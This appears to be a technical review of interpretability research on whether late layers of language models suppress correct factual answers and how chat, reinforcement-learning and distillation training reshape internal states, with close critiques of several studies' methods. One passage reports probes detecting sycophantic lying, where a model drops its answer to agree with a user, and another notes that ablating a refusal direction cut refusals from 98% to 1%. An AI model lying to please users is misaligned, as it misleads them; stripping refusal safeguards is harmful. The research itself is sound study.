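- When the dimension is lower and the index is above 1, TRACE computes a second set of scores, $t$, that blends the last layer with several earlier ones. It combines them with the last layer's scores, $b$, as $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is 1, −1 or 0.
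- When the dimension is lower and the index is at most 1, TRACE goes back to the scores at layer 0, provided that even the best candidate has a typical token probability below 37% at the last layer.

One TruthfulQA question shows the kind of error the first correction is meant to fix. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the true answer leads from layer 0 to layer 39, but at the last layer the false answer "21 years old" moves ahead by 0.42 in average log-probability. TRACE returns to layer 31, where the true answer leads by 10.56, and restores that answer.

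Ranade tested 15 models on TruthfulQA and on two sets from HaluEval, a collection that pairs correct responses with hallucinated ones. With the same settings throughout, TRACE raised MC1 in all 45 combinations of model and test, by 12.26 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 47.20 points, for Gemma-3-1B.

### Where the gains come from

Readings from intermediate layers can improve a multiple-choice score, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that later layers overwrite correct answers. TRACE compares only the answers that the test supplies. One of them can score above the others at layer 31 while thousands of other tokens score higher still, so ranking first among the supplied answers does not mean that the model was about to produce it.

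The three tests also differ in how much they depend on recall. HaluEval-Sum pairs a faithful summary of a document with a hallucinated one, so the relevant facts are in the prompt. The mean gain was 17.0 points on HaluEval-Sum, 13.1 on HaluEval-QA and 6.7 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval-Sum, 13 of the 15 models started below the 50% that guessing would give. TRACE raised Gemma-3-1B from 30.2% to 77.4%, but always picking the summary the model originally scored lower would have given 69.8%. A baseline so far below chance suggests that the scoring favours some feature of the false summaries, perhaps their length or wording.

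Only the first of the three corrections replaces the final answer with one from a clearer earlier layer. When Ranade disabled the other two, the mean gain fell from 12.26 points to 2.10. The first correction never applies when there are only two candidate answers, so all of the remaining gain comes from TruthfulQA, where it is about 6.3 points. The correction changed the answer to 37.4% of the TruthfulQA questions. The changes that did not add to the net gain either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out.

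The mixing correction sometimes pushes in the opposite direction. With $\lambda = -1$, the combined score is $2b - t$, or $b + (b - t)$. This amplifies the difference between the last layer and the blend with earlier ones, much as DoLa does. If this improves an answer, the late layers were probably moving the right way. Ranade reports how often TRACE mixes scores, but gives only one figure for both signs of $\lambda$.

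The correction that returns to layer 0 has little to do with recalled facts. Attention has not yet run at that depth, so the state at each position contains only the token at that position. The score of a word in a candidate answer therefore depends on the word before it, and the question can affect it only through the prompt's last token. Ranade acknowledges that this readout reflects the input token, and so excludes it from the effective dimension and from the search for the clearest layer. Yet it accounts for every HaluEval gain in the six models with an index of at most 1, including 30 points for Phi-4-Reasoning on HaluEval-Sum. These gains must come from regularities in how the candidates are worded. The Qwen3-14B example raises a similar doubt, since the true answer already leads at layer 0. Scoring the candidates without the question would show how much of such a lead comes from wording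 alone.

Some individual cases are also doubtful. Ranade's first example of suppression is a question about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The supposedly truthful answer, "yes", leads until the last layers favour "not both drinks". But a gin and tonic contains gin, so by this description the late layers corrected a mistake. Another question is about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. All 15 models ended on an astrological stereotype, and TRACE recovered the true answer, that zodiac signs do not correlate with personality, in 12 of them. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, it recovered that answer from layer 3. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that the logit lens's top predictions are hard to trust at such early layers, where they are mostly uncommon tokens.

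The absence of losses depends partly on the settings. Ranade kept them fixed for all models but doesn't mention using separate data to choose them, and tested alternatives on the same 45 combinations. An effective-dimension threshold of exactly 1 lowered MC1 in five combinations, while 1.0005 lowered it in none. For its blended scores, TRACE samples the stack at depths such as 0.2692 and 0.5769, which equal 7/26 and 15/26. Gemma-3-1B, the model with the largest gains, has 26 layers. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Ranade developed the method on a model of that depth. A test on new models and questions with the same settings would be more convincing.

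### The reasoning models in the TRACE results

The grid includes five models trained specifically for reasoning, and some score above 1 on the weight-based index while others score below. The index compares properties of the final normalization and a middle attention block with those of an early attention block. Ranade interprets a value above 1 as a sign that late layers amplify the evidence from earlier ones, and a lower value as a sign that they drift away from it.

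| Model | Index | Correction for simple contests | TruthfulQA MC1, before and after | Mean MC1 gain, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.66 | Mixing | 35.7% → 40.6% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.48 | Mixing | 32.4% → 40.5% | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.18 | Mixing | 33.9% → 42.2% | 5.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 0.57 | Layer 0 | 29.3% → 42.6% | 9.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.27 | Layer 0 | 34.2% → 39.3% | 16.4 |

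These models differ on the index, though they should be similar if reasoning training had a uniform effect on the late layers and the index measured it. The index seems to follow the model family. The three Gemma models, which are not in this group, range from 5.18 to 11.91, and Meta's original LLaMA models range from 0.13 to 0.21. The gains do not separate the reasoning models from the others either.

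Most importantly, the grid doesn't include any model's starting checkpoint. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Ranade would have needed to test Qwen2.5-32B alongside DeepSeek's model and Phi-4 alongside Phi-4-Reasoning. The index of 1.18 might come from Qwen2.5, from distillation, or from both. The scoring also places each candidate directly after the question, so the reasoning models never write the chain of thought they were trained to write.

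### Answers that appear only near the output

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, reports a very different pattern on the same 817 TruthfulQA questions. Gao applied the logit lens to base models and looked for the first layer where the correct answer's opening token ranked in the top ten of the entire vocabulary. In Mistral-7B, 26.8% of correct answers never reached the top ten before the last layer. The share was about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, 85.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, 89.8% in Gemma-7B and 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B. Gao calls this late crystallization, meaning that facts stay implicit in the residual stream and abruptly become explicit predictions at the end. Because these answers were not visible in the middle layers, they cannot have visibly lost a lead there.

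However, the measure does not distinguish answers that form late from answers that never form. If the correct token never enters the top ten at an intermediate layer, Gao assigns it to the last layer, whether or not it reaches the top ten in the model's output. The correct answers are the test's reference answers, which the models scored highest on only about a fifth of the questions. A control task shows the problem. When Gao asked the same models to classify the sentiment of sentences, late crystallization occurred in only 0.5% of cases for Qwen and 2.0% for Mistral, but in 100% for Pythia and Gemma, because they could not do the task without examples.

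Using the first token is also a problem because TruthfulQA answers are often full sentences, such as the one about Chinese zodiac signs, and the first word need not carry the fact. Gao found similar timing for later tokens in a sample of 100 questions. Even so, the analysis should identify when the model first favours the word that determines whether the answer is correct.

In one robustness check, Gao multiplied the output of the final normalization by 1.2, and the share of late answers in Qwen rose from 85.9% to 87.6%. At a factor of 1.5, it was 95.7%. This scaling multiplies all logits by the same positive number, which should not change their order, so rounding or a software problem may have affected these rankings.

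Still, other work makes late formation plausible. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the gap between the two highest logits stayed at or below 0.3 until about 85% of the way through the layers, then grew beyond 4 within three layers. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) found that linear probes could read properties of chemical elements, such as the atomic number, from the middle layers of Llama models. But when Llama-3-8B completed "The atomic number of Mg is", the token "12" entered the top 50 only in much later layers. Gao's measure would therefore have recorded the fact as late, even though probes could decode it earlier.

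Lei and Cooper also found that when the prompt asked for an element's atomic number, a probe could recover the element's group in the periodic table from the middle layers, but much less well from the later ones. This is a loss of information with depth, but not overwriting in the sense used here, because the prompt did not ask for the group.

Some wrong answers arise earlier in the process. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. For the vast majority of queries that the models answered correctly, the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the output of at least one intermediate MLP block. They trace hallucinations either to MLP blocks failing to add the needed information about the subject or to attention failing to extract the right answer from that information.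 Neither fault requires late layers to displace a correct answer that already ranked first.

Multiple-choice tests provide further evidence against widespread overwriting. *The Hard Decision Layer* tested four chat models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Accuracy among the answer letters stayed near chance until one layer, then jumped. For Qwen3-4B on a test of common sense, it rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and ended at 86%. In most cases accuracy held steady or continued to rise after the jump. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception on graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy fell from 41% to 32%, so at least nine of those 100 questions went from right to wrong. Steady accuracy elsewhere can hide similar changes if as many questions go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

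### When the prompt supplies the wrong answer

The clearest experimental case of a late reversal involves misleading examples in the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B eight examples of a classification task, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In logit-lens readouts, "dog" ranked above "cat" on nearly 100% of items at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Liu then copied attention outputs at five layers from a matched prompt with balanced labels into the misleading run, which restored 89% of the probability that "dog" had lost.

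The patching shows that the misleading labels act through attention, but it does not place the whole effect in the late layers. Three of the five patched layers were 7, 9 and 10, at or before the depth where the lens still favoured "dog". The strongest single layer, layer 14, recovered only 6.7%. Accuracy also fell to 49% with balanced labels, so something in the upper layers makes "dog" less likely even without misleading examples. Liu used only descriptions of dogs for the lens analysis, so a lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would also have scored 100%. Reversing the labels and testing descriptions of cats would rule this out, but Liu reports that check only for the models' final answers.

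Even if Liu's description of the reversal is correct, it differs from a failure of recall. In Liu's case, the wrong answer is in the prompt, and attention can copy it from there. When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the wrong answer comes from the weights, as does the right one. Studying conflicts between the prompt and the weights therefore cannot show how often conflicts occur between two answers stored in the weights.

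The same caution applies to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes could read the right count from intermediate states, but the last layer raised the probability of a wrong answer, one based on a simple heuristic, by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in LLaMA. The last MLP block caused almost all of the suppression. Here, too, the model works out the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

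*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2's last layer lowered the probability of correctly recalled capitals and other correct predictions, and described this as a guard against overconfidence. Subtracting a constant vector from the last layer's residual stream reduced the effect. The suppression appeared in several models, but the evidence for the proposed explanation, that the last MLP block favors "safe" predictions, comes from the GPT-2 family. The suppression does not always cause an error, because a correct answer can lose probability and still rank first.

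### How much depends on the readout

TRACE and MechLens can both be right about the same answer, even though they use the same questions and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the first words of four candidate answers rank 3,000th, 5,000th, 8,000th and 9,000th in the vocabulary at layer 20. The first candidate has a lead that it may later lose by TRACE's method, but it is absent until the end by MechLens's method. Whether this counts as overwriting or late formation depends on which tokens the researcher compares.

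The type of lens also matters. When Gao repeated the Qwen analysis with a tuned lens, the share of late answers barely changed (85.7% instead of 85.9%), but the average layer of first appearance fell from 27.3 to 25.1. If the late answers all count as layer 28, the remaining 14% must first appear at about layer 23 on average with the raw lens and at about layer 8 with the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* may explain this difference. It found that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's early predictions, so a correct answer that begins with a common word could enter the top ten without any recall.

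TRACE's effective dimension also doesn't reliably identify competition between answers. Its threshold is 1.0015, which, with two eigenvalues, means that the smaller one is less than a thousandth of the larger. At this threshold, about 95% of TruthfulQA questions count as contests with several directions. The calculation also leaves out the last layer, where the answer flips in the Qwen3-14B example. A better example of competition is the question of what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The correct answer, that cats can't ask, ranks first at an intermediate layer, but several false answers stay close to it throughout, and "catnip" ranks first at the end.

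On this evidence, the letter-counting errors are the most convincing cases of suppression, and Liu's misleading labels are a probable one. Both concern answers that the model derives from the prompt. For facts stored in the weights, the last layer of GPT-2 reduces the probability of correct answers, and TRACE finds candidates that lead in the middle layers of newer models and then lose. But Ranade did not patch the late layers to show that they caused the change, and some of the early leads come from wording. Late formation fits many of the answers in Gao's base models, though an unknown share of them never formed. In a pilot with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3%, so the pattern can change a great deal between a base model and its chat version, before any reasoning training.

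## What had chat training already changed?

Developers often apply reasoning training to a model that has already had chat training, and researchers often compare reasoning models with chat models. A difference between a base model and a reasoning model may therefore have arisen before reasoning training began. Comparisons of base and chat models show how much change to expect from chat training alone.

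### Where a model checks a fact

The most direct comparison is in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). They studied three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: base, chat, and one with supervised fine-tuning only. The models read four worked examples and then a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

Each false statement had a true partner with a different subject, here "The city of Paris is in France". The researchers ran both statements, then ran the false one again with a single internal state copied from the true one, which is a form of activation patching. For the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they recorded

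$$M_i^{\ell} = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

with the patch in place. A high value means that this one state pushes the answer towards "TRUE". Averaging over all pairs gives a map with one cell for each combination of layer and position.

In both base and chat models, the patches that mattered were at the subject, the object ("France") and the last token. Across seven datasets, the base and chat maps correlated at 0.981 to 0.998 for Llama and 0.984 to 0.999 for Mistral. The correlations were similar for the fine-tuned versions, except for one Mistral model. It tended to answer "TRUE" to false statements in one dataset, so almost any patch seemed to work.

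Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and gave the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. Since only a few positions matter, most cells are probably zero in both maps, and agreement on those cells raises the correlation. Suppose a map has 320 cells, of which 20 have the value 1 and the rest are zero. If three of the 20 fall to 0.5 in the second model, the correlation is still 0.98. In the actual Llama maps, the largest difference in any cell was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the dataset, and a difference of 0.5 is at least a fifth of a map's full range before binning. The procedure would also hide a new site whose effect stayed in the lower half of the range. And because each map has its own scale, the comparison can't show whether patches have a stronger effect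 overall in one of the models.

The researchers also tested facts from the fine-tuning data, in case their other datasets differed too much from it. The correlation for Llama was again 0.998. But the examples they give, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, are facts that a base model can already recall, so they don't show where a model stores a fact that first appears in chat training.

### Copying states between the two models

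In a second experiment, Du and colleagues copied states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always shifted the post-trained model's answer towards "TRUE", as its own states would. States from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. The paper presents these results as heat maps without summary figures, so we cannot be more precise than "almost always" and "often".

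The training history may explain the asymmetry. The post-trained model's upper layers started as copies of the base model's, so they could already read base states, and further training apparently didn't remove that ability. Post-training seems to have changed the states that the lower layers produce, and the base model's upper layers were never trained on those new states.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. Under a narrower interpretation that also fits, a state from the chat model could contain the same fact as before, along with other information, perhaps about how to respond, that disrupts the base model. A failed patch from chat to base is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from the chat model at that depth. A successful patch from base to chat is more informative, because it shows that the base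 model's version of the fact still works in the chat model at that depth.

### A direction that stayed in place

In the same study, Du and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. They averaged the states for each group at layer 12 of Llama and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector can be used for both probing and steering. For each test, they computed the direction from five datasets and applied it to a sixth.

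To measure steering on false statements, they took the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ before steering, $P$, and after it, $\tilde{P}$, and computed

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}.$$

If steering moves the average from −0.9 to 0.81, the effect is 1.71/1.9, or 0.90. A value of 1 would mean that the model labels every false statement as true with full confidence. An equivalent formula applies to true statements. The table gives the results for Llama.

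| Test set | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model | Steering the chat model: own direction, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79, 0.83 |
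| Element symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73, 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62, 0.66 |

On the chat model, the base model's probe was more accurate than the chat model's own probe in three of the six tests, and at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate in the others. The base model's direction also steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own direction did. In Mistral, their steering effects differed by no more than 0.02.

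The results for cities also show a change, with the same base probe classifying 81% of statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the chat model. Because the direction is the same in both tests, the states must have moved, either further apart along it or to a better position relative to the probe's threshold. Chat training can therefore preserve a direction while changing how well a probe separates the states along it.

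Chat training changed the direction tied to refusals. Removing the chat model's own version of this direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's version left them at 95%. Whether a direction transfers from the base model to the chat model therefore depends on the property it represents.

### How far the result reaches

The statement gives these models both the city and the country, so they only have to recognize whether the two belong together, which can be easier than naming the country unprompted. Two of the seven datasets in the patching experiment compare numbers, as in "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three", and involve no geographical or historical knowledge. The maps also don't rank the answers at each layer, so they can't show whether chat training makes overwriting more common. No model in the study had been trained for reasoning.

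The probe results might reflect differences in wording between true and false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the text alone, and they performed close to chance on most datasets of this type. In one transfer test, a text-only classifier scored 0.50, while published probes on two Llama-2 models had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

The choice of prompt is a more serious limit. Du and colleagues gave base and chat models the same plain statements, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that a base probe would work on a chat model in an ordinary conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on prompts that also asked the model to judge correctness. For factual tasks, the two kinds of probe found almost perpendicular directions in the early and middle layers.

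Chat training also changed the truth direction for one kind of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detect sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They used the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an 8B and a 70B Llama model, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both, but 0.59 and 0.62 in their chat versions. Transfer across simple factual statements, as in the table above, therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to statements made under social pressure.

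### More confidence in wrong answers

Chat models are usually more confident than base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, units in the last MLP block that raise or lower the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of tokens. Of the ten they selected in each model, eight were the same in the base and chat versions of Llama, and nine in Mistral, so these neurons did not explain the difference.

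*The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026, tested five base models and their chat versions on 22,267 questions from two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while each chat version made between 560 and 2,061.

Part of this increase comes from the chat template. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 as a chat model with its template, but only 108 as a chat model with a bare question. Removing the template eliminated 85% of the additional errors, compared with about two thirds in Qwen3-8B and half in Mistral-7B. The study attributes most of the increase to changes in the weights, but by this calculation that could be true only of Mistral. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base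 models saw two worked examples and the chat models with a bare question saw none.

Checkpoints from the Tülu 3 project, all derived from Llama-3.1-8B, show how the model changed at each training stage. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of questions, but errors still grew from about 4% to 13% of all confident answers. The last stage is similar to reinforcement learning for reasoning, but these figures describe the model's output and not its layers.

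The paper's figures need some caution because its results for Mistral conflict. One table gives the model's accuracy as 52.3% before chat training and 41.6% after it, but a breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48% on the same questions. Different prompts might explain the conflict, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

For a sample of confident answers, the study used the logit lens to find the layer from which the model's final answer stays in the lead. In the 32-layer Mistral, chat training moved the average only from 27.9 to 28.4 for errors and from 27.2 to 27.3 for correct answers. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, it moved from about layer 32 to layer 35 for both. However, the released Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model that acquired its thinking mode by distillation, so chat training may not be the cause.

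In some individual cases, the right answer also falls in rank in later layers. Asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3-8B answered "Saskatoon" with a probability of 0.987. The right answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 and 14th just before the last layer. This isn't overwriting in the strict sense, which would require Regina to have ranked first. Without the same readings from the base model, we also can't tell whether chat training caused the drop.

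### What the probes can and cannot locate

*The Alignment Paradox* places the damage in the final output scores. As part of its argument, the researchers trained linear probes on Mistral's internal states to distinguish confident correct answers from confident errors. They did this before and after ten passes of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

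| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before DPO | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| AUROC after DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |

With a variant of DPO that limits how far the model can separate the two responses, the probe scored 0.779 at layer 16 and 0.807 at layer 24. After either kind of training, a probe on the middle layers ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 77% to 81% of pairs. According to the paper, these results imply that the internal states still separate true answers from false ones and that only the final scores are distorted.

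The "before" model was probably a chat model, although the paper calls it "Mistral-7B Base". Its count of confident errors in the DPO experiments matches that of Mistral-7B-Instruct, while the real base model made only 97, far fewer than the 2,000 used for the probes. The table therefore most likely shows what additional preference training does to a chat model. Even the chat model made fewer than 2,000 confident errors by the paper's counts, so some of the examples may have come from another model.

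The probes may also have learned something other than truth. In the breakdown by dataset, 72% of the chat model's confident errors came from PopQA, compared with about 50% of its confident correct answers. If the probe's examples had the same proportions, guessing that every TriviaQA answer is correct would give an AUROC of 0.61. A probe could do better by recognizing questions about well-known subjects, which models answer correctly more often. The paper's main text cites the results as evidence that the states do not retain the right answer, while its appendix cites them as evidence that truthfulness survives. The probes tested only whether the model's answer was correct, not whether the states contained the right answer.

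Even a flawless probe could not show where the damage occurs. Stable accuracy means that the information is still decodable, but the model may have stopped using it at any layer. The researchers also trained a new probe for each model, which can hide a change in the direction that encodes the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the choice of probe matters. On the same trials, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and one fitted under different instructions had 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on their validation examples. The Mistral data also contain a sign of earlier change. The appendix to *The Alignment Paradox* reports that the chat model's predictions at layer 16 were already much less spread out than the base model's.

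### Changes below the last layers

Swapping parts between two checkpoints tests the location more directly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined one checkpoint's lower layers to another's upper layers (model stitching) and also copied states between checkpoints. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in all six base models and in their post-trained versions. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected them.

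The correction came from weights in the middle layers. From mid-depth onwards, it was present in the states at the positions after the statement, which hold the question and the answer cue. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed in the four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one of them. So training can change the answers through layers well below the output while probe accuracy stays near its maximum. The probes in *The Alignment Paradox* cannot rule out this possibility.

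Post-training can also make the answers worse. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made them less able to tell the difference, although probes could separate the two kinds of text well. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, and Laubrock used stitching to trace it to the early layers. Neither task requires the model to produce a stored fact, and authorship is a property of the text in the prompt.

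*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also points to the middle layers, but the evidence is weak. In a test with 80 pairs of responses, copying states from the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version made the base version favour the responses people preferred, most strongly around layer 8 of 16. But a regression meant to support this gave layer 8 a negative coefficient, which would mean that larger differences between the models went with smaller gains.

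*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, suggests that the layer at which a model uses information can also move. It compared the layer where a probe worked best with the layer where patching had the greatest effect. In two small base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, these layers were at most two apart. In the instruct versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B, patching had the greatest effect ten layers after the probe worked best. Only Qwen3-0.6B was tested in both versions, and both instruct models are distilled hybrids like Qwen3-8B. The delay could therefore come from chat training, distillation or both.

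## Do reinforcement learning and distillation change where facts appear across layers?

Chat training mostly leaves the sites of factual recall in place. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether this also holds for reasoning training by applying a lens or activation patching to the same factual questions in matched base, chat and reasoning checkpoints. Existing studies compare internal states without reading out an answer, remove layers without tracing a fact, or trace the answers to mathematics problems. In the closest comparison, the distilled model's internal states differ from the base model's much more than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning do. None of these studies shows a fact moving to a different layer.

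### Comparing internal states

Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, come closest to a direct test. (The current version of the paper has "Parametric" in its title instead of "Hierarchical".) They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 64 layers, and measured how far the internal states of three later models differ from it:

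- **Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct** is Alibaba's chat model.
- **QwQ-32B** is Alibaba's reasoning model, which the company trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B** is DeepSeek's distilled version of the base model.

The test texts are questions and statements about medical codes. For example, one question asks for the description of code 57.95 in a classification of hospital procedures, and the matching statement gives it (replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter). Each model processed the question and the statement separately. Zhang and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token after every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the base model's state for the same text. The table gives the average similarities over 100 codes.

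| Variant | Text | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 | All layers | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Question | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.729 (layer 64) |
| Chat | Statement | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.871 (layer 64) |
| Reasoning | Question | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.810 (layer 64) |
| Reasoning | Statement | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.876 (layer 64) |
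| Distilled | Question | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.634 (layer 36) |
| Distilled | Statement | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.778 (layer 64) |

In every variant, the states for questions differ more from the base model's than the states for statements do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how a model processes a question but leaves the stored facts largely unchanged. This would fit their finding that reasoning models recall such codes better.

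However, the chat model shows the same pattern. The gap between statements and questions is 0.011 for the reasoning model and 0.010 for the chat model, so it can arise without reasoning training. An earlier version of the paper also reported that similarity for questions fell to 0.65–0.73 in the middle layers of models trained with reinforcement learning, but in the table the reasoning model averages 0.942 in those layers and never falls below 0.810. Only the distilled model comes near that range.

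Another possible, simpler cause of the gap is that the models predict different tokens after a question. The last token of a question is normally a question mark, and the late layers at that position prepare the next token. A base model might continue with another question or a list of options, while a post-trained model has learned to begin a reply. Their continuations probably differ less after a complete statement. This explanation fits the chat and reasoning models, whose similarity is lowest at the last layer. It fits the distilled model less well, because its similarity for questions is lowest at layer 36, in the middle of the stack.

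Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's internal state for the question with its state for the statement. In the reasoning model, the two states had an average similarity of 0.336, so changing the text altered the state far more than post-training did.

### What the similarity scores can miss

Cosine similarity does not locate a fact. Suppose that a state has only two coordinates, and that it is (10, 1) in the base model and (10, −1) in the reasoning model. Then

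$$\cos = \frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} = 0.98.$$

If the sign of the second coordinate determines whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" scores higher, the two models give opposite answers despite this high similarity. The states (10, 1) and (1, 1) have a lower similarity of 0.77, but they give the same answer because their second coordinates have the same sign. We therefore can't conclude from the similarity scores that facts have moved or disappeared in the distilled model, which scores low, or that they have stayed where they were in the reasoning model, which scores high.

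Real states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for such differences. The similarity averages 0.95 for the reasoning model's questions. At that value, the part of the reasoning model's state perpendicular to the base model's state is still 31% as long as the full state ($\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 0.31$). Researchers could remove some of what all prompts share by subtracting each model's average state before comparing the states. If that average is (10, 0) in both models of the example, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity drops from 0.98 to −1.

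The statements are also a weak test of stored facts because they contain the answer. A model can process the words "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter" in much the same way before and after training, whether or not its weights connect them with code 57.95. Statements with deliberately wrong descriptions would be a useful control. If their similarity were equally high, the measure would reflect how the models process medical text rather than stored facts about the codes.

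It is also unclear how many of these facts the base model could retrieve. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, it chose the right description 22% of the time when it had to answer directly, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. A prompt that led it through the classification step by step raised its accuracy to 40%.

Even a better measure would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in these models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The reasoning model also had supervised fine-tuning. The distilled model's states may have moved furthest simply because its training changed the weights most. Fine-tuning the same base model on a similar number of responses without reasoning would show how much of the change comes from the reasoning traces.

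Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-Small-24B, using the 2503 base and chat versions and the reasoning model Magistral-Small-2507. They published the curves without a table of values, so the effect sizes are hard to compare with those in Qwen. This comparison would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because Mistral first fine-tuned the reasoning model on traces from a larger one.

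### Removing layers during factual recall

Another approach is to remove one layer at a time and see which removals reduce accuracy most. If reasoning training moved factual recall to other layers, the layers that matter most might change too. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested this on four variants each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed a layer by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero. The models then answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 primary-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 500 harder problems from MATH500.

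| Variant | Qwen family | Llama family |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Distilled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Reinforcement learning | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL-Zoo |

The models in the last row are particularly useful here because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no chat training or distillation in between. Each therefore forms a matched pair with its base model. The distilled Llama model also forms a matched pair with its base model, but the distilled Qwen model, which started from a mathematics model, does not.

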